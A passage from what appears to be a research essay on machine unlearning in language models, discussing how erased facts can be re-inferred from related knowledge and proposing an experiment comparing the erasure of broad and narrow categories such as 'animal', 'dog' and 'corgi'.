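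In John's case, removing either supporting fact would stop the inference. Removing the fact that John needs insulin would affect little else, but removing the fact that insulin treats diabetes would damage the model's knowledge of medicine. Removing a specific fact completely could therefore damage a lot of other knowledge if the only way to stop a model from inferring that fact were to remove general knowledge.

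It may be acceptable for an unlearned model to infer some of the removed facts, depending on the goal of unlearning. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) compares unlearning single Wikipedia articles with retraining a model without them. It distinguishes between facts that the retrained model can still infer from other articles and facts that it cannot predict. If the goal is to match retraining, an unlearned model should still know the inferable facts, just as a classifier retrained without pictures of the sea still recognised most of them as natural scenes. But unlearning meant to keep a diagnosis secret fails if the model can still infer the diagnosis.

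How well the model knew a fact before unlearning also matters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses a powerful language model to judge whether a target can be inferred from related knowledge, and warns that models often have weak knowledge of rare entities. Ignoring this can make unlearning look more effective than it is. For example, a model might seem to forget corgis more easily than dogs only because it knew less about corgis before unlearning.

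### What erasing a category would involve

None of these experiments erases a category such as "animal", "dog" or "corgi" from a language model. Wybitul and colleagues came closest by removing biology, but they did not compare this with removing narrower targets.

The work on reconstruction does suggest how a concept's level might matter. A model that forgets everything about corgis except that they are dogs can still infer that they bark, because dogs do, but not that they have short legs. If it also forgot that corgis are dogs, it could no longer infer that they bark.

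If an engineer instead removes a model's general knowledge of dogs, the model could recover much of it from its knowledge of corgis, labradors and beagles. Preventing this might require removing facts about dozens of breeds. Broad categories could therefore be harder to remove completely, because each of their descendants provides evidence about them. This would be a problem of persistence as well as propagation, since later training on a few breeds might restore the general concept.

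To test this, researchers could unlearn "animal", "dog" and "corgi" in separate copies of a model, using equally varied text for each. They would then ask what belongs to each target category, which features it shares with related categories, and which features set it apart. They would use only questions that the original model answered correctly, so that facts it never learned don't count as successfully unlearned. Comparing answers to direct questions with answers to questions that require inference would show whether broad concepts are easier to reconstruct.
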